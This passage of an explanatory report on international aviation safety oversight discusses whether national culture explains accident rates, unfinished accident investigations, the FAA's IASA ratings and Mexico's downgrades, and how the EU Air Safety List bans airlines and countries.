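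*Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety* combined measures of political instability with accident records from 1996 to 2022 and found more accidents in less stable countries, after accounting for other variables. Weak regulation is one possible reason, but unstable countries may also neglect airports, lose trained staff or have relief and military flights going into dangerous places. The association does not show which of these factors contribute to the accidents.

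Corruption is even harder to measure. An inspector who takes a bribe can fill in the same checklist as one who examined the aircraft, and an audit that relies heavily on documents may accept both. If this is common, some countries with decent scores have poor oversight in practice, and studies based on the scores will underestimate how much real inspections matter. Like staff shortages, corruption and interference would affect safety largely by weakening oversight, so adding their effects to the effect of oversight would count the same accidents twice.

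### Does national culture explain the gap?

Income alone could not explain the differences in death risk that Barnett found for 2000–2007. Countries such as Singapore and South Korea had reached rich-country levels of income or life expectancy, yet their airlines as a group had almost the same safety record as those of newly industrialised countries such as Brazil and India. Together, these "advancing" nations had a death risk much closer to that of the poorest group than to that of the traditional rich countries.

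Barnett speculated that economic and cultural factors might both play a part. He drew on the work of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who used surveys to score countries on several dimensions of culture. One is power distance, or how far people defer to authority. A deferential first officer may hesitate to challenge a captain's mistake. Another is individualism, which Barnett took to include a readiness to go beyond standard rules when an emergency doesn't fit them. On both dimensions, advancing nations scored almost the same as the poorest group and very differently from rich countries.

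Enomoto and Geisler's regression gives the idea some support. Countries that scored 10 points higher on power distance had about five more accidents over the 43 years, after adjustment for flights, income and weather. More individualist countries had fewer. In standardised terms, the effect of power distance was about as large as that of income, and both were tiny compared with the effect of the number of flights. However, the regression included no measure of government oversight. If countries with high power distance also tend to have weak authorities, some of the apparent effect of culture is due to oversight.

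Some countries in the data also fit the theory badly. Malaysia has the highest power distance score, 104, but had 0.8 accidents per million flights, while the United States scores 40 and had 4.5. China and Indonesia have similar scores, 80 and 78, but their accident rates differ tenfold. The Arab countries share a single set of scores in Hofstede's data, so this measure of culture cannot explain any of the difference between Qatar, with 2.8 accidents per million flights, and Sudan, with 135.

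The strongest evidence against a mainly cultural explanation is how fast the advancing nations improved. Barnett found little difference between them and the poorest countries in 1987–1996. By 2008–2012, they had almost caught up with the rich countries, and their death risk per flight was one eleventh of the poorest group's. They later fell behind again, but deep habits of deference are unlikely to change as quickly as these accident records did, and terrain does not change at all. South Korea's airlines had no passenger deaths in 2008–2012, though many commentators blamed the country's culture after an Asiana jet crashed at San Francisco in 2013. Even with that crash included, South Korea's death risk since 2008 was below 1 in 75 million.

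Cockpit recordings give more direct evidence of what crews do. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed transcripts of 172 accidents involving airlines from 42 countries. They coded whether each remark raised a safety concern and how colleagues responded. In all but two of the accidents, a crew member raised a concern, but sometimes nobody acted on it. For instance, before a Kalitta freighter stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a light near the runway.

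Culture did play some part. Noort and colleagues found that power distance helped explain how much crews spoke up. They also found that juniors spoke up less when colleagues responded badly, although poor responses accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Their sample contains no uneventful flights, so it can't show how often a timely warning prevents an accident. Their findings do weaken the simple explanation that crashes happen because first officers stay silent. Culture may make a crew less likely to recover from trouble, but it poorly explains tenfold or larger differences between countries.

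### Unfinished accident investigations

Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens is responsible for investigating it. IATA found that for accidents from 2019 to 2023, states had completed 63 per cent of investigation reports in line with the rules. The figure was only 19 per cent in Africa and 60 per cent in the next-lowest region, Latin America and the Caribbean.

An unfinished investigation can leave the cause of an accident in place. If misleading runway markings contributed to a crash and nobody publishes a report, the airport may keep the markings and other airlines may never hear of the problem. African airlines can still learn about faults in the aircraft they fly from foreign investigations, but those reports are unlikely to cover a local runway, a local airline's training or an authority's failure to inspect the airline.

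No one knows how many accidents this causes. The countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States completed 81 per cent of their reports, the highest share of any region, yet their airlines' accident rate is well above the world average. Completing reports is evidently not enough if airlines and authorities don't act on them. A low completion rate may also be mainly a symptom of underfunding, since a government that can't pay airline inspectors probably can't pay accident investigators either.

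The missing reports also make it harder to explain Africa's accident rate. Since 2018, African airlines have had most of the accidents that IATA could not classify precisely, in some cases because it had too little information. Comparing causes between regions can mislead even where reports exist, because a thorough investigation usually uncovers more errors than a brief one. Oster and colleagues therefore assign each accident a single cause, the event that started the sequence, but they still have to leave out accidents whose cause nobody established.

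## How does the United States rate other countries' oversight?

A government that distrusts another country's oversight can use its power under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention to restrict that country's flights. The United States bases such restrictions on its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA), in which the FAA places a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones with their own aircraft.

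### From a crash on Long Island to a public list

On 25 January 1990, a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel on its way to New York and crashed on Long Island. American investigators mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and not telling air traffic control that they had an emergency. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned XXXIV* describes how the crash also led Congressman Jim Oberstar to ask Anthony Broderick, a senior FAA official, who was checking foreign airlines. Broderick answered that the airlines' home authorities were responsible and that the FAA had no power to audit them. In December 1990, the newspaper Newsday ran a five-part series on the poor safety records of some foreign airlines.

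The FAA found its legal basis in Article 6 and in air transport agreements. The FAA explains that the standard American agreement lets either government request talks about the other's safety standards, and restrict the other's airlines if a problem is not corrected within a reasonable time. *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (FAA, 2016) reports that FAA teams then visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the United States. One foreign authority had no flight operations inspectors. The FAA formally established the programme in August 1992 and decided in September 1994 to publish the results. Its first assessments had found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities.

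The first public ratings had three categories: acceptable, conditional and unacceptable. The last two differed only in whether the country's airlines already flew to the United States when the FAA assessed it, though "unacceptable" sounded worse than "conditional". In 2000 the FAA merged the two into today's Category 2 to end the confusion.

### What starts an assessment

The process for an unrated country starts when one of its airlines applies to the US Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, for permission to fly to the United States or to carry an American airline's code on its flights. DOT then asks the FAA to evaluate the country's aviation authority. The FAA spent five days in Kazakhstan in September 2026, for example, and Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*, calls the visit a key step towards Air Astana flights to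 the United States.

The FAA used to receive many requests for assessment from countries that had no airline or no suitable aircraft for the route. Under a policy it published in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, it now assesses an unrated country only after an airline has applied.

For countries already in Category 1, the FAA carries out a risk analysis at least once a year and whenever it receives new safety information. The policy sorts the risk factors into five groups:

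- *Economic authority:* new or existing flights and code-shares with the United States, and any matters DOT is currently emphasising.
- *Governance and safety culture:* for example, whether the authority contracts out its oversight, leaves known problems unresolved, or has airlines that wet-lease aircraft to airlines in other countries.
- *IASA information:* the time since the last assessment and any sign that the rating no longer holds.
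- *ICAO requirements:* poor USOAP findings, neglected action plans, or audit information more than two years old.
- *FAA information:* results of ramp inspections, complaints about airlines, and inquiries from Congress.

The policy gives no weights or thresholds, so outsiders can't work out which country the FAA will assess next. If the analysis points to a problem, the FAA may first raise it informally with the authority. If the authority does not deal with it, the FAA starts the formal process. In urgent cases, the FAA can skip the informal stage or change the rating immediately.

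### From checklist to rating

The FAA asks the authority to complete a checklist before the visit. This is voluntary but speeds up the assessment. The checklist that Mexico answered in 2026 had 339 questions, according to El Financiero's *EU evalúa de nuevo a la AFAC* (2026). The FAA groups the questions under ICAO's eight critical elements but covers only personnel licensing, the operation of aircraft and airworthiness, not airports, air traffic management or security. An IASA rating is therefore a more specific measure of airline supervision than the overall USOAP score.

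A team then visits the authority, usually for a week. It consists of a leader, at least one inspector for operations and maintenance, and a lawyer specialising in international aviation law. The FAA can rely on other trustworthy information instead of a visit.

After the visit, the team writes a detailed report. If the team found breaches of ICAO standards, the FAA invites the authority to final discussions, where the authority can show what it has corrected since the visit. Both sides sign a record that marks each finding as open or closed, and the FAA then decides the rating. A country that was in breach at the time of the visit can therefore keep Category 1 if it corrects the problems quickly enough.

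An FAA assessment can take about 18 months. The FAA audited India's aviation authority in October 2021, held consultations in April 2022 and carried out further reviews that July and September. It confirmed India's Category 1 rating in April 2023, as EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) reports.

To reach Category 1, a country must meet the standards for all eight critical elements. Failing one is enough for Category 2. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five kinds of deficiency that can lead to the lower rating:

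1. The country lacks the laws or regulations it needs to certify and oversee airlines.
2. The authority lacks the expertise, resources or organisation to do so.
3. Its technical staff do not have adequate training and qualifications.
4. It does not give inspectors enough guidance to enforce the standards.
5. It keeps poor records of certification and does too little continuing surveillance.

Mexico's 2026 assessment shows how strict IASA is compared with USOAP. Quadratín México's *La aviación mexicana recibe informe de la FAA con 21 observaciones* (2026) reports that the FAA made 21 findings. If each finding concerned one of the 339 questions, Mexico satisfied the other 318, or 94 per cent. As a USOAP score, that would be far above the world average of 69 per cent. Under IASA, however, a country can lose its Category 1 rating if the other 6 per cent leave a single critical element unmet.

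After a downgrade, the FAA gives the country's aviation authority a corrective action plan and holds an online meeting to agree on deadlines. Technical help requires a separate agreement between the two governments. The country stays in Category 2 until it requests and passes a reassessment, or until the FAA removes it from the list for inactivity.

### What Category 2 does

The 2022 policy also introduced restrictions that begin before any downgrade, when the FAA formally notifies a Category 1 country of a reassessment.

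| Type of service | After notification of a reassessment | In Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing flights to the United States | Continue at current levels | Continue at current levels, under closer FAA surveillance |
| New or additional flights with the airline's own aircraft | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| New flights with an aircraft and crew from a US airline or an authorised Category 1 airline | Not mentioned in the policy | Allowed |
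| US airline codes on the country's flights | Frozen at current levels | Not allowed |
| Domestic flights and flights to other countries, without a US code | Not affected | Not affected |

The purpose of the rating explains the exception for wet leases. If a Bangladeshi airline hired a jet and crew from a Category 1 airline for a new route from Dhaka to New York, the Category 1 airline's national authority, which meets ICAO standards, would supervise the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The Category 1 airline must also have permission to serve the United States with its own aircraft.

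In its overview of the programme, the FAA says that a downgrade freezes code-shares at existing levels. But when it downgraded Mexico in 2021, it stopped American airlines from selling any Mexican-operated flights under their own codes. Mexican airlines could still put their codes on flights operated by American airlines, because the FAA supervised those flights.

Category 2's treatment of existing flights is harder to justify on safety grounds. A country with 100 daily flights to the United States can keep them all, while a country with the same deficiencies and no flights cannot start one. If an authority cannot supervise its airlines properly, a flight that began last year is not obviously safer than one that would begin next month. Extra FAA surveillance reduces the risk somewhat, but American inspectors still see little of what happens at the airline's home base. Category 2 limits the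 growth of the risk and puts pressure on the foreign government, but it gives passengers on existing flights only modest protection.

### Why the FAA tightened the rules in 2022

Before 2022, the limits took effect only at the downgrade, so an airline could add American routes while the FAA was still investigating its home authority. The freeze at notification now prevents this. The FAA also stops accepting approvals and certificates from the authority under bilateral safety agreements. One reason the FAA gave for the change was to protect itself from outside pressure to delay its safety work, which suggests that such pressure exists.

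The disadvantage of the freeze is that airlines lose the chance to grow before the FAA has established that anything is wrong. A process as long as India's could hold them back for 18 months and still end in Category 1. It is unclear how consistently the FAA applies the freeze. In November 2026, while Mexico's assessment was under way, CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes* described Mexican airlines as trying to take advantage of newly reopened routes from Mexico City.

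The FAA also shortened the time that inactive countries stay on the list. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) had provided for removing a country after four years if its airlines had no flights to the United States or code-shares with American airlines, and its authority had little contact with the FAA. The FAA later cut the period to two years because it concluded that a rating becomes unreliable after that long without this kind of contact. An outdated Category 1 rating can give travellers false confidence, and an outdated Category 2 rating can look like an unfair punishment.

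A Category 2 country with no flights to the United States can be removed from the list without correcting anything, which raises the share of listed countries in Category 1. If its airlines later want to fly to the United States, the FAA will have to assess the country again.

### Mexico's downgrade, 2021 to 2023

The FAA reassessed Mexico's civil aviation authority, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), from October 2020 to February 2021 and downgraded the country on 25 May 2021. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021) mentions "several areas of non-compliance" without naming them. Aviación al Día (2022) reported at least 28 deficiencies and attributed them to Mexican airlines, although the FAA had assessed the authority.

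In December 2026 Mexico's transport ministry admitted that three FAA audits over 15 years had found the same failings, according to El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026). AFAC, the country's civil aviation agency, had too small a budget and too few technical staff, and its safety inspectors' training and the national legislation were out of date.

The downgrade came at a bad time for Mexico's airlines because traffic with the United States was growing fast. In May 2021 they had 30.7 per cent of about 3.3 million seats between the two countries, according to Routes' *US-Mexico market exceeds pre-pandemic levels*, and schedules for July showed almost 3.8 million. If Mexican airlines had kept the same number of seats while the market grew to that size, their share would have fallen to about 27 per cent:

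30.7% × 3.3 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 26.7%

A freeze alone would therefore reduce an airline's share by about 13 per cent. Airgways' *México disminuye presencia EEUU* (2021) gives the actual passenger shares of two low-cost airlines for May and July. Volaris's share fell from 13.7 to 12.6 per cent, a relative drop of 8 per cent, and Viva Aerobus's fell from 7.6 to 5.8 per cent, a relative drop of 24 per cent. Viva's drop is too large for a freeze alone to explain.

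The ban on changes to service also prevented Aeromexico from using 40 new aircraft on American routes, so the airline kept flying older jets that cost more to run, according to AirInsight. Viva suspended the launch of seven routes, and Volaris postponed flights to Los Angeles from Mexico City's new Felipe Ángeles airport.

Estimates of the total cost come from the industry. By August 2022 a Mexican tourism business council and a university research centre estimated that the country's airlines had lost $460 million and 2.3 million passengers. That is $200 per passenger, which looks more like lost ticket revenue than lost profit. Skift (2023) reported that in June 2023 Diana Olivares, the head of the airlines' chamber, put the damage at more than $1 billion. The tourism council and the airlines' chamber both had an interest in getting the government to act, so their figures may be too high.

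The pandemic also makes the effect of the rating hard to isolate. Mexican airlines' share of all the country's international traffic fell from 31.8 per cent in 2019 to 22.3 per cent in the first four months of 2021, before the downgrade, according to Mexico Business News' *Mexico’s Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation*. A year later, with Mexico in Category 2, the share had recovered to 24.6 per cent. The share might well have recovered further without the restrictions, but the downgrade did not cause most of the fall since 2019.

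These losses give the rating its force. Airlines cannot hire government inspectors or change aviation law, but they can lobby the politicians who can. After the downgrade, their chamber called on AFAC and the federal government to "urgently take the technical, human and budgetary measures necessary" to regain Category 1, Aviacionline reported.

The FAA also helped, signing technical assistance agreements with AFAC and sending teams of experts several times over two years, according to *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). In June 2022 the Mexican government still expected to recover its rating by the end of that year, but the FAA did not restore it until 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade.

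Mexico risks losing its FAA Category 1 rating again, three years after regaining it. FAA inspectors returned in August 2026 and made 21 findings, which deputy transport minister Tania Carro told El Financiero were the same as last time. The FAA plans to review Mexico's corrections from 16 to 18 December 2026 and announce the result in February 2027. To avert a second downgrade in six years, Mexico is giving its aviation agency, AFAC, more money and 100 new employees, according to *FAA-Herabstufung* on the German news site airliners.de.

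Mexico's experience suggests that a downgrade can prompt a burst of fixes without securing lasting funding for the aviation authority. The findings could still be less serious this time than before, since two audits can both find a staff shortage even if one shortage is much larger. But airlines probably push less urgently for more staff and money once the country regains its rating.

### Which countries are in Category 2 now?

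The FAA list of 18 April 2025 was still the latest in mid-November 2026. It has 84 entries, and four of them are in Category 2:

- Bangladesh
- six Eastern Caribbean states that share one aviation authority and one rating: Grenada, Saint Lucia, Dominica, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Kitts and Nevis
- Russia
- Venezuela

India could also be downgraded. The FAA placed it in Category 2 from January 2014 until 2015 and carried out a new five-day review in November 2026. The Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that the inspectors had finished and briefed senior Indian officials, but the FAA has not announced a result. A downgrade would directly affect only Air India's flights for now, because no other Indian carrier has direct flights to the United States, according to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026).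 It would also prevent other Indian airlines from starting such flights with their own aircraft.

### Objections to the ratings

With only two grades, a country that fails one critical element gets the same rating as a country that fails all eight. Category 1 can include both an excellent authority and one that barely passed, so a traveller cannot infer from it that a country's oversight is of high quality. The old system had a third category, but it measured whether a country had American flights, not how bad its oversight was. Two grades suit decisions about whether airlines may expand, and governments that want more detail can consult ICAO's scores.

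The FAA's published reasons are also too general for outsiders to check whether it treats similar countries alike. In its announcement about Mexico, the FAA said only that a Category 2 country has either inadequate laws or an authority that falls short in areas such as expertise, staff training, records or inspections. It used almost the same words about Costa Rica in 2019 (reported by the Flight Safety Foundation) and about Israel (reported in Claims Journal, 2012).

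The rated authority receives the full report and could publish it, so some of the secrecy is the choice of the countries that the FAA rates. Mexico's aviation authority, AFAC, sealed the American audits for five years on national security grounds, according to El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026). The FAA could still publish which critical elements a country failed without revealing anything sensitive, and ICAO already publishes scores for each element.

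The list also leaves out more than 100 of ICAO's 193 members, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operators and crews, notes that the Democratic Republic of the Congo is also missing, and that a country may be unrated simply because none of its airlines fly or plan to fly to the United States. This limit is reasonable for the FAA, whose authority over foreign airlines covers only flights and code-shares with an American connection, but it makes the list a poor guide for someone choosing a domestic flight in Central Africa.

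People suspect commercial motives because a downgrade can benefit American airlines. While Mexico was downgraded, its airlines could not expand, but foreign competitors could add flights. DOT also handles trade disputes over air routes, and the FAA's risk analysis takes account of DOT's priorities and inquiries from Congress. Commercial or political interests could therefore influence which countries the FAA examines, even if its inspectors judge them fairly. But American airlines also lose something, because they can no longer sell seats on the downgraded country's flights under their own codes.

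The timing of Mexico's upgrade is evidence against such motives. In August 2022 the coordinator of Mexico City's main airport took take-off and landing slots from three American and three Mexican airlines, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-7-11* (2025) describes. American officials raised concerns in March, June and October 2023 without resolving them. If the FAA had used the rating as a bargaining tool, it probably would not have restored Mexico's rating in September 2023, in the middle of the dispute. The two policies also diverged in 2026, when DOT lifted restrictions on Mexican flights from Mexico City while the FAA was auditing AFAC.

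Being a close American ally does not seem to protect a country reliably either. Israel was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012. These cases make it unlikely that the ratings simply follow American commercial or foreign policy, but they can't rule out some influence on individual decisions. Publishing the risk analysis and the main findings would make such influence much easier to judge.

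## How does the European Union ban airlines?

The EU Air Safety List names the airlines that the European Union keeps out of its airspace for safety reasons. A banned airline loses its existing flights to the EU, which makes a listing harsher than the American Category 2 rating, under which a country's airlines keep their existing flights. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which airlines go on the list, and safety experts from the member states vote on each change. The EU bans 154 airlines, most of them because of failings at the authority that supervises them.

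### The crashes of 2004 and 2005

In January 2004 a Boeing 737 of the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea near Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002, but it kept flying to France, and its passengers had no easy way to learn of the ban. In August 2005 a jet of the Colombian airline West Caribbean crashed in Venezuela with 160 people on board, nearly all from the French island of Martinique. Air Freight News' *European Union prohibits flights by Armenia-based carriers* traces the EU's list of banned airlines to crashes in 2004 and 2005 that killed hundreds of European travellers.

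Each EU country used to decide for itself which foreign airlines to ban. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) replaced this with a single list that all member states must enforce. Member states had until 16 February 2006 to send the Commission their own bans and the reasons for them, and the Commission then had a month to decide which ones should apply throughout the EU. The Commission gave the airlines 10 working days to read the evidence and respond, according to the European Commission (2007). The first list, published in March 2006, included more than 90 airlines, mainly from Africa.

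### The grounds for a ban

An annex to the regulation sets out what the Commission must consider:

1. *Serious deficiencies at the airline.* The evidence must be verified. It can come from ramp inspections, from accidents that point to deeper faults, from a well-founded ban in a non-EU country, or from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which issues the safety permits that foreign airlines need for commercial flights to the EU.
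2. *An airline that cannot or will not correct them.* One sign is that it answers questions late or evasively.
3. *An authority that cannot or will not supervise its airlines.* It may refuse to cooperate when an EU country raises a concern, or ICAO's audits may show that it does not enforce the standards.

The standards are mostly ICAO's, so the EU generally doesn't require foreign airlines to follow European rules. The annex contains no scores or thresholds, so the Commission judges each case on its merits. This lets it weigh very different kinds of evidence, but an airline can't calculate in advance whether it will be banned. The Commission may ban one airline or every airline certified in a country.

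### From evidence to ban: Air Express Algeria

EASA and the member states must send the Commission any information that could affect the list, and the Commission must check at least every three months whether the list needs changing. In June 2026, it added only one airline, Air Express Algeria. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1317 de la Comisión* (2026), the regulation containing the 48th update, describes the case step by step.

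The airline applied to EASA for a permit on 2 June 2025. EASA found no verifiable evidence that the airline maintained a training programme for its pilots, and refused the permit on 19 December. Eight other findings were still open because the airline had not properly analysed their causes.

On 4 March 2026 the Commission told the airline and the Algerian authority that it would put the case before the EU Air Safety Committee, which consists of experts from all member states. An airline in this position can read the relevant documents, comment in writing and speak to the committee.

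At the hearing on 19 May, Air Express Algeria did not dispute EASA's findings. But it could not adequately explain why it had no training programme or flight training records, so it could not show that all its pilots were fully qualified. The committee also learned that the airline had flown medical evacuations to the EU under the rules for private flights, although these were commercial flights that required a permit.

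The Algerian authority told the committee that the airline had corrected everything except for setting up a compliance department, which would be ready in September. The airline then said that its corrections would take until the end of the year. The authority had supposedly placed the airline under closer surveillance, so the contradiction made the Commission doubt that the authority knew what was happening at the airline.

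The committee normally votes by qualified majority, and the Commission cannot simply adopt a ban that the committee has rejected. This time the experts were unanimous, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 June and published it on 10 June. It took effect the next day, less than six months after EASA's refusal. That refusal had already barred the airline from commercial flights to the EU, so the listing mainly added a public warning and a ban on overflights.

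### Urgent bans and appeals

If an airline's flights are likely to pose a serious risk that member states' own urgent measures have not resolved, the Commission can act faster by imposing a provisional ban after only consulting the committee. Within 10 working days, it must bring the matter back to the committee under the normal voting rules and confirm, change, extend or withdraw the ban.

A member state can also immediately ban an airline from its own territory in response to an unforeseen danger. It must immediately inform the Commission and ask it to update the common list. If the Commission declines to list the airline, the member state may keep its national ban only for a safety problem that specifically affects that country.

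A banned airline usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It does so under the EU's general treaty rules, because Regulation 2111/2005 creates no special appeal. The court examines whether the Commission acted lawfully and does not inspect the airline. The ban normally stays in force during the case, so correcting the deficiencies may well let the airline return to Europe sooner.

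### What a listing prevents

Annex A of the list contains the banned airlines. They may not even cross EU airspace on the way to somewhere else (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?*).

Annex B lists airlines that may fly to the EU only under restrictions, and currently has two entries. Iran Air may use any of its aircraft except its Fokker 100s and Boeing 747s. North Korea's Air Koryo may use only two specific Tupolev Tu-204s.

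Airlines in either annex can still serve Europe through a wet lease, in which they hire aircraft and crew from an airline that is not banned. Nepal Airlines, for example, could sell tickets from Kathmandu to Frankfurt this way if it had the traffic rights. The FAA makes a similar exception for Category 2 countries. The European Parliament and Council extended the bans to leased aircraft so that a banned airline could not fly to Europe on behalf of one with a clean record.

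The same regulation requires whoever sells a ticket to tell the passenger at booking which airline will operate each flight. If the airline changes later, the passenger must be told as soon as possible, and no later than check-in or boarding.

The duty also covers flights outside Europe if they are part of a journey that began in the EU. If a traveller books a single trip from Paris to Pokhara via Kathmandu, and the seller then moves the last flight to a banned Nepali airline, she can refuse that flight and claim a refund or another route, although the EU cannot stop it from taking off.

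### Why the EU bans whole countries

An airline's certificate is only as reliable as the authority that issued it, so the Commission can ban every airline certified by a failing authority. The ban also covers airlines certified later, since a company could otherwise get a new certificate from the same authority and start flying to Europe. Liberia and Sierra Leone are on the ban list, although the Commission names no airline from either country.

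A well-run airline can thus lose access to Europe because of failings it has no power to correct. The list includes 20 Nepali operators. International bodies have demanded reforms from Nepal, including splitting its aviation authority, which both regulates aviation and provides services such as air traffic control. The split requires a law, which airlines cannot pass. The Kathmandu Post's *15 ministers, 15 years later, Nepal’s aviation overhaul remains grounded* (2026) reports that the split was still unfinished in June 2026, after 15 years and 15 tourism ministers.

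An EU ban can do harm beyond flights to Europe. Nepal's tourism minister says the ban also keeps Nepali airlines out of other important markets and makes insurance more expensive for visitors (Peoples' Review, *Nepal steps up diplomatic, legal efforts to exit EU flight ban*, 2026). Airlines from a country facing a ban can defend themselves. Before banning all Armenian airlines in 2020, the EU heard the country's aviation authority and six of the airlines (EUbusiness, *Ban for Armenian airlines in EU Air Safety List update*).

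The Commission can also exempt an airline that shows it is safe. It banned TAAG Angola Airlines in July 2007 and the rest of Angola's airlines in November 2008, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. TAAG moved to the restricted list in 2009 and came off it in April 2019, while most Angolan airlines remain banned.

TAAG's exemption took almost 12 years, and it shows the risk of judging an airline separately from its national aviation authority. EASA put TAAG under closer surveillance in November 2024 because of serious unresolved problems. An audit in April 2025 produced 16 findings, and another a year later closed the most serious problem but found 12 new breaches. EASA has in effect taken over part of the supervision that Angola should provide. It could hardly do this for every airline in 16 countries, which is the best practical argument for country-wide bans.

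It is therefore only partly fair to call these bans collective punishment. They are meant to protect passengers from airlines that nobody has reliably checked, and safe airlines suffer because outsiders can't easily tell them from unsafe ones. But this defence weakens the longer a ban lasts, because a safe airline has had more time to prove itself and needs a realistic way to do so.

### How Kyrgyzstan got off the list

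The EU banned Kyrgyzstan's airlines in October 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026. The reforms that ended it began only in 2022, with support from the president, and included more money for the country's aviation authority, new inspectors and a revised aviation law.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, the authority reassessed every airline under the new rules, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to 8. (ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) counts seven, after five suspensions.) Some of the 13 lost certificates may have belonged to companies that barely flew. Still, weak authorities tend not to refuse certificates, so this was better evidence of change than a new law.

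An EU team visited from 23 to 27 March 2026 and inspected the authority and two airlines, AeroStan and Avia Traffic. It found that the authority and the airlines had working systems, but it made 23 observations and 12 recommendations. One weakness was in the supervision of non-destructive testing, the methods that maintenance companies use to find hidden cracks without damaging a part. By the hearing on 20 May, the authority reported dealing with 19 of the observations and 7 of the recommendations.

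The Commission therefore judged the progress sufficient, though incomplete. It asked for reports before each committee meeting and stressed that the authority needed stable leadership and continued government support. Member states will also prioritize ramp inspections of Kyrgyz aircraft. Mexico's repeated problems with the FAA show why such monitoring is sensible. The removal does not automatically reopen routes to Europe, since each airline still needs a permit from EASA.

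A country-wide ban can also change airlines' interests. The stronger Kyrgyz airlines could not return to Europe until their government dealt with the weaker ones, so they had a reason to support stricter certification.

### Who is on the list now

The June 2026 list was apparently still the latest on 4 December 2026. The Commission updated the list in December 2024 and December 2025, so another update may come soon.

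The November 2009 figures below come from Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, and the 2024 figures come from the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024).

| | November 2009 | December 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines from countries with a general ban | at least 228 | 100 | 126 |
| Countries with a general ban | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| Airlines banned individually | 5 | 29 | 28 |
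| All banned airlines | at least 233 | 129 | 154 |

Of the 126 airlines under general bans, 34 are from Tanzania, 20 from Nepal, 13 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 12 from Sudan, 10 from Libya, 9 from Armenia, 8 from Suriname, 7 from Angola and 5 from Congo (Brazzaville). Afghanistan, Equatorial Guinea and Eritrea have two each, and Djibouti and São Tomé and Príncipe one each. The other two of the 16 countries, Liberia and Sierra Leone, account for none of the 126.

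Of the remaining 28 airlines, 22 are Russian, including Aeroflot. The Commission first listed Russian airlines in April 2022, after Russia had allowed them to fly hundreds of leased foreign aircraft without valid certificates of airworthiness. The Commission has not banned every airline certified in Russia. The other six are Air Express Algeria, Air Zimbabwe, Avior Airlines of Venezuela, Iran Aseman Airlines, and Fly Baghdad and Iraqi Airways of Iraq. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reports that the Commission banned these six for serious safety deficiencies.

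The length of the EU's list is a poor measure of how many dangerous airlines it keeps out of Europe. Tanzania's 34 entries include several balloon companies and a skydiving business, and many of Nepal's are helicopter operators. Few of these operators would have flown to Europe anyway. The list grew by 25 entries between December 2024 and June 2026, but excluding Tanzania it shrank from 128 to 120.

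Listing such companies still warns Europeans who might fly with them on holiday and prevents other airlines from leasing their aircraft for flights to the EU. However, the Commission has usually not examined each small operator. A general ban is therefore a warning about the national aviation authority, and travellers can't tell from the list whether one Tanzanian operator is safer than another.

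### Why removal can take years

A country leaves the list when it has corrected the deficiencies that led to the ban and there is no other reason to keep it there. Travel Tomorrow reports that Moldova did this after two years of work. Armenia has been trying to get off the list since 2020.

Armenia and the Commission describe Armenia's progress differently. Armenia had resolved 40 of 41 issues by November 2024, according to ARKA's *Keeping Armenian airlines on the EU's "blacklist" is a technical matter*. Those issues came from an ICAO audit, according to Armenpress' *Armenian aviation authority reports major reforms toward lifting EU ban*, but an EU team found further problems during a visit in September 2025. The Armenian authority called these problems purely technical, with no direct effect on flight safety, the news site pan.am reported. In June 2026 the Commission still saw significant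 systemic deficiencies in areas such as the supervision of flight operations and inspectors' qualifications. It planned to consider another visit in the third quarter, but in November Armenia was still on the list and looking for ways to speed up its removal, according to ARKA.

Both sides can cause delays. The Commission asked Libya for information in June 2025, received it in December and discussed it with the Libyan authority the following May. Nepal's minister says the current government resumed contact with the EU on the matter after a three-year gap.

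The timetable for updating the list also lengthens the wait for removal. The Commission updated the list about every four months between March 2006 and November 2009, but has done so only every five and a half months on average since then. A country that narrowly misses one committee meeting may have to wait another half a year, although under the regulation airlines are supposed to be removed as soon as possible once they have corrected their deficiencies.

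The Commission may apply a stricter test to countries already on the list than to others. ICAO found serious deficiencies in Algeria's certification, surveillance and resolution of safety issues in February 2025. By May 2026 the Algerian authority had carried out only 12 per cent of its planned corrections in operations, licensing and airworthiness. Yet the Commission banned only one Algerian airline and ordered more ramp inspections of the others, while all of Armenia's airlines stayed banned despite the country's progress. Algeria's larger airlines may have good inspection records, which would justify the difference, but the Commission did not give this as a reason.

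### Could politics influence the list?

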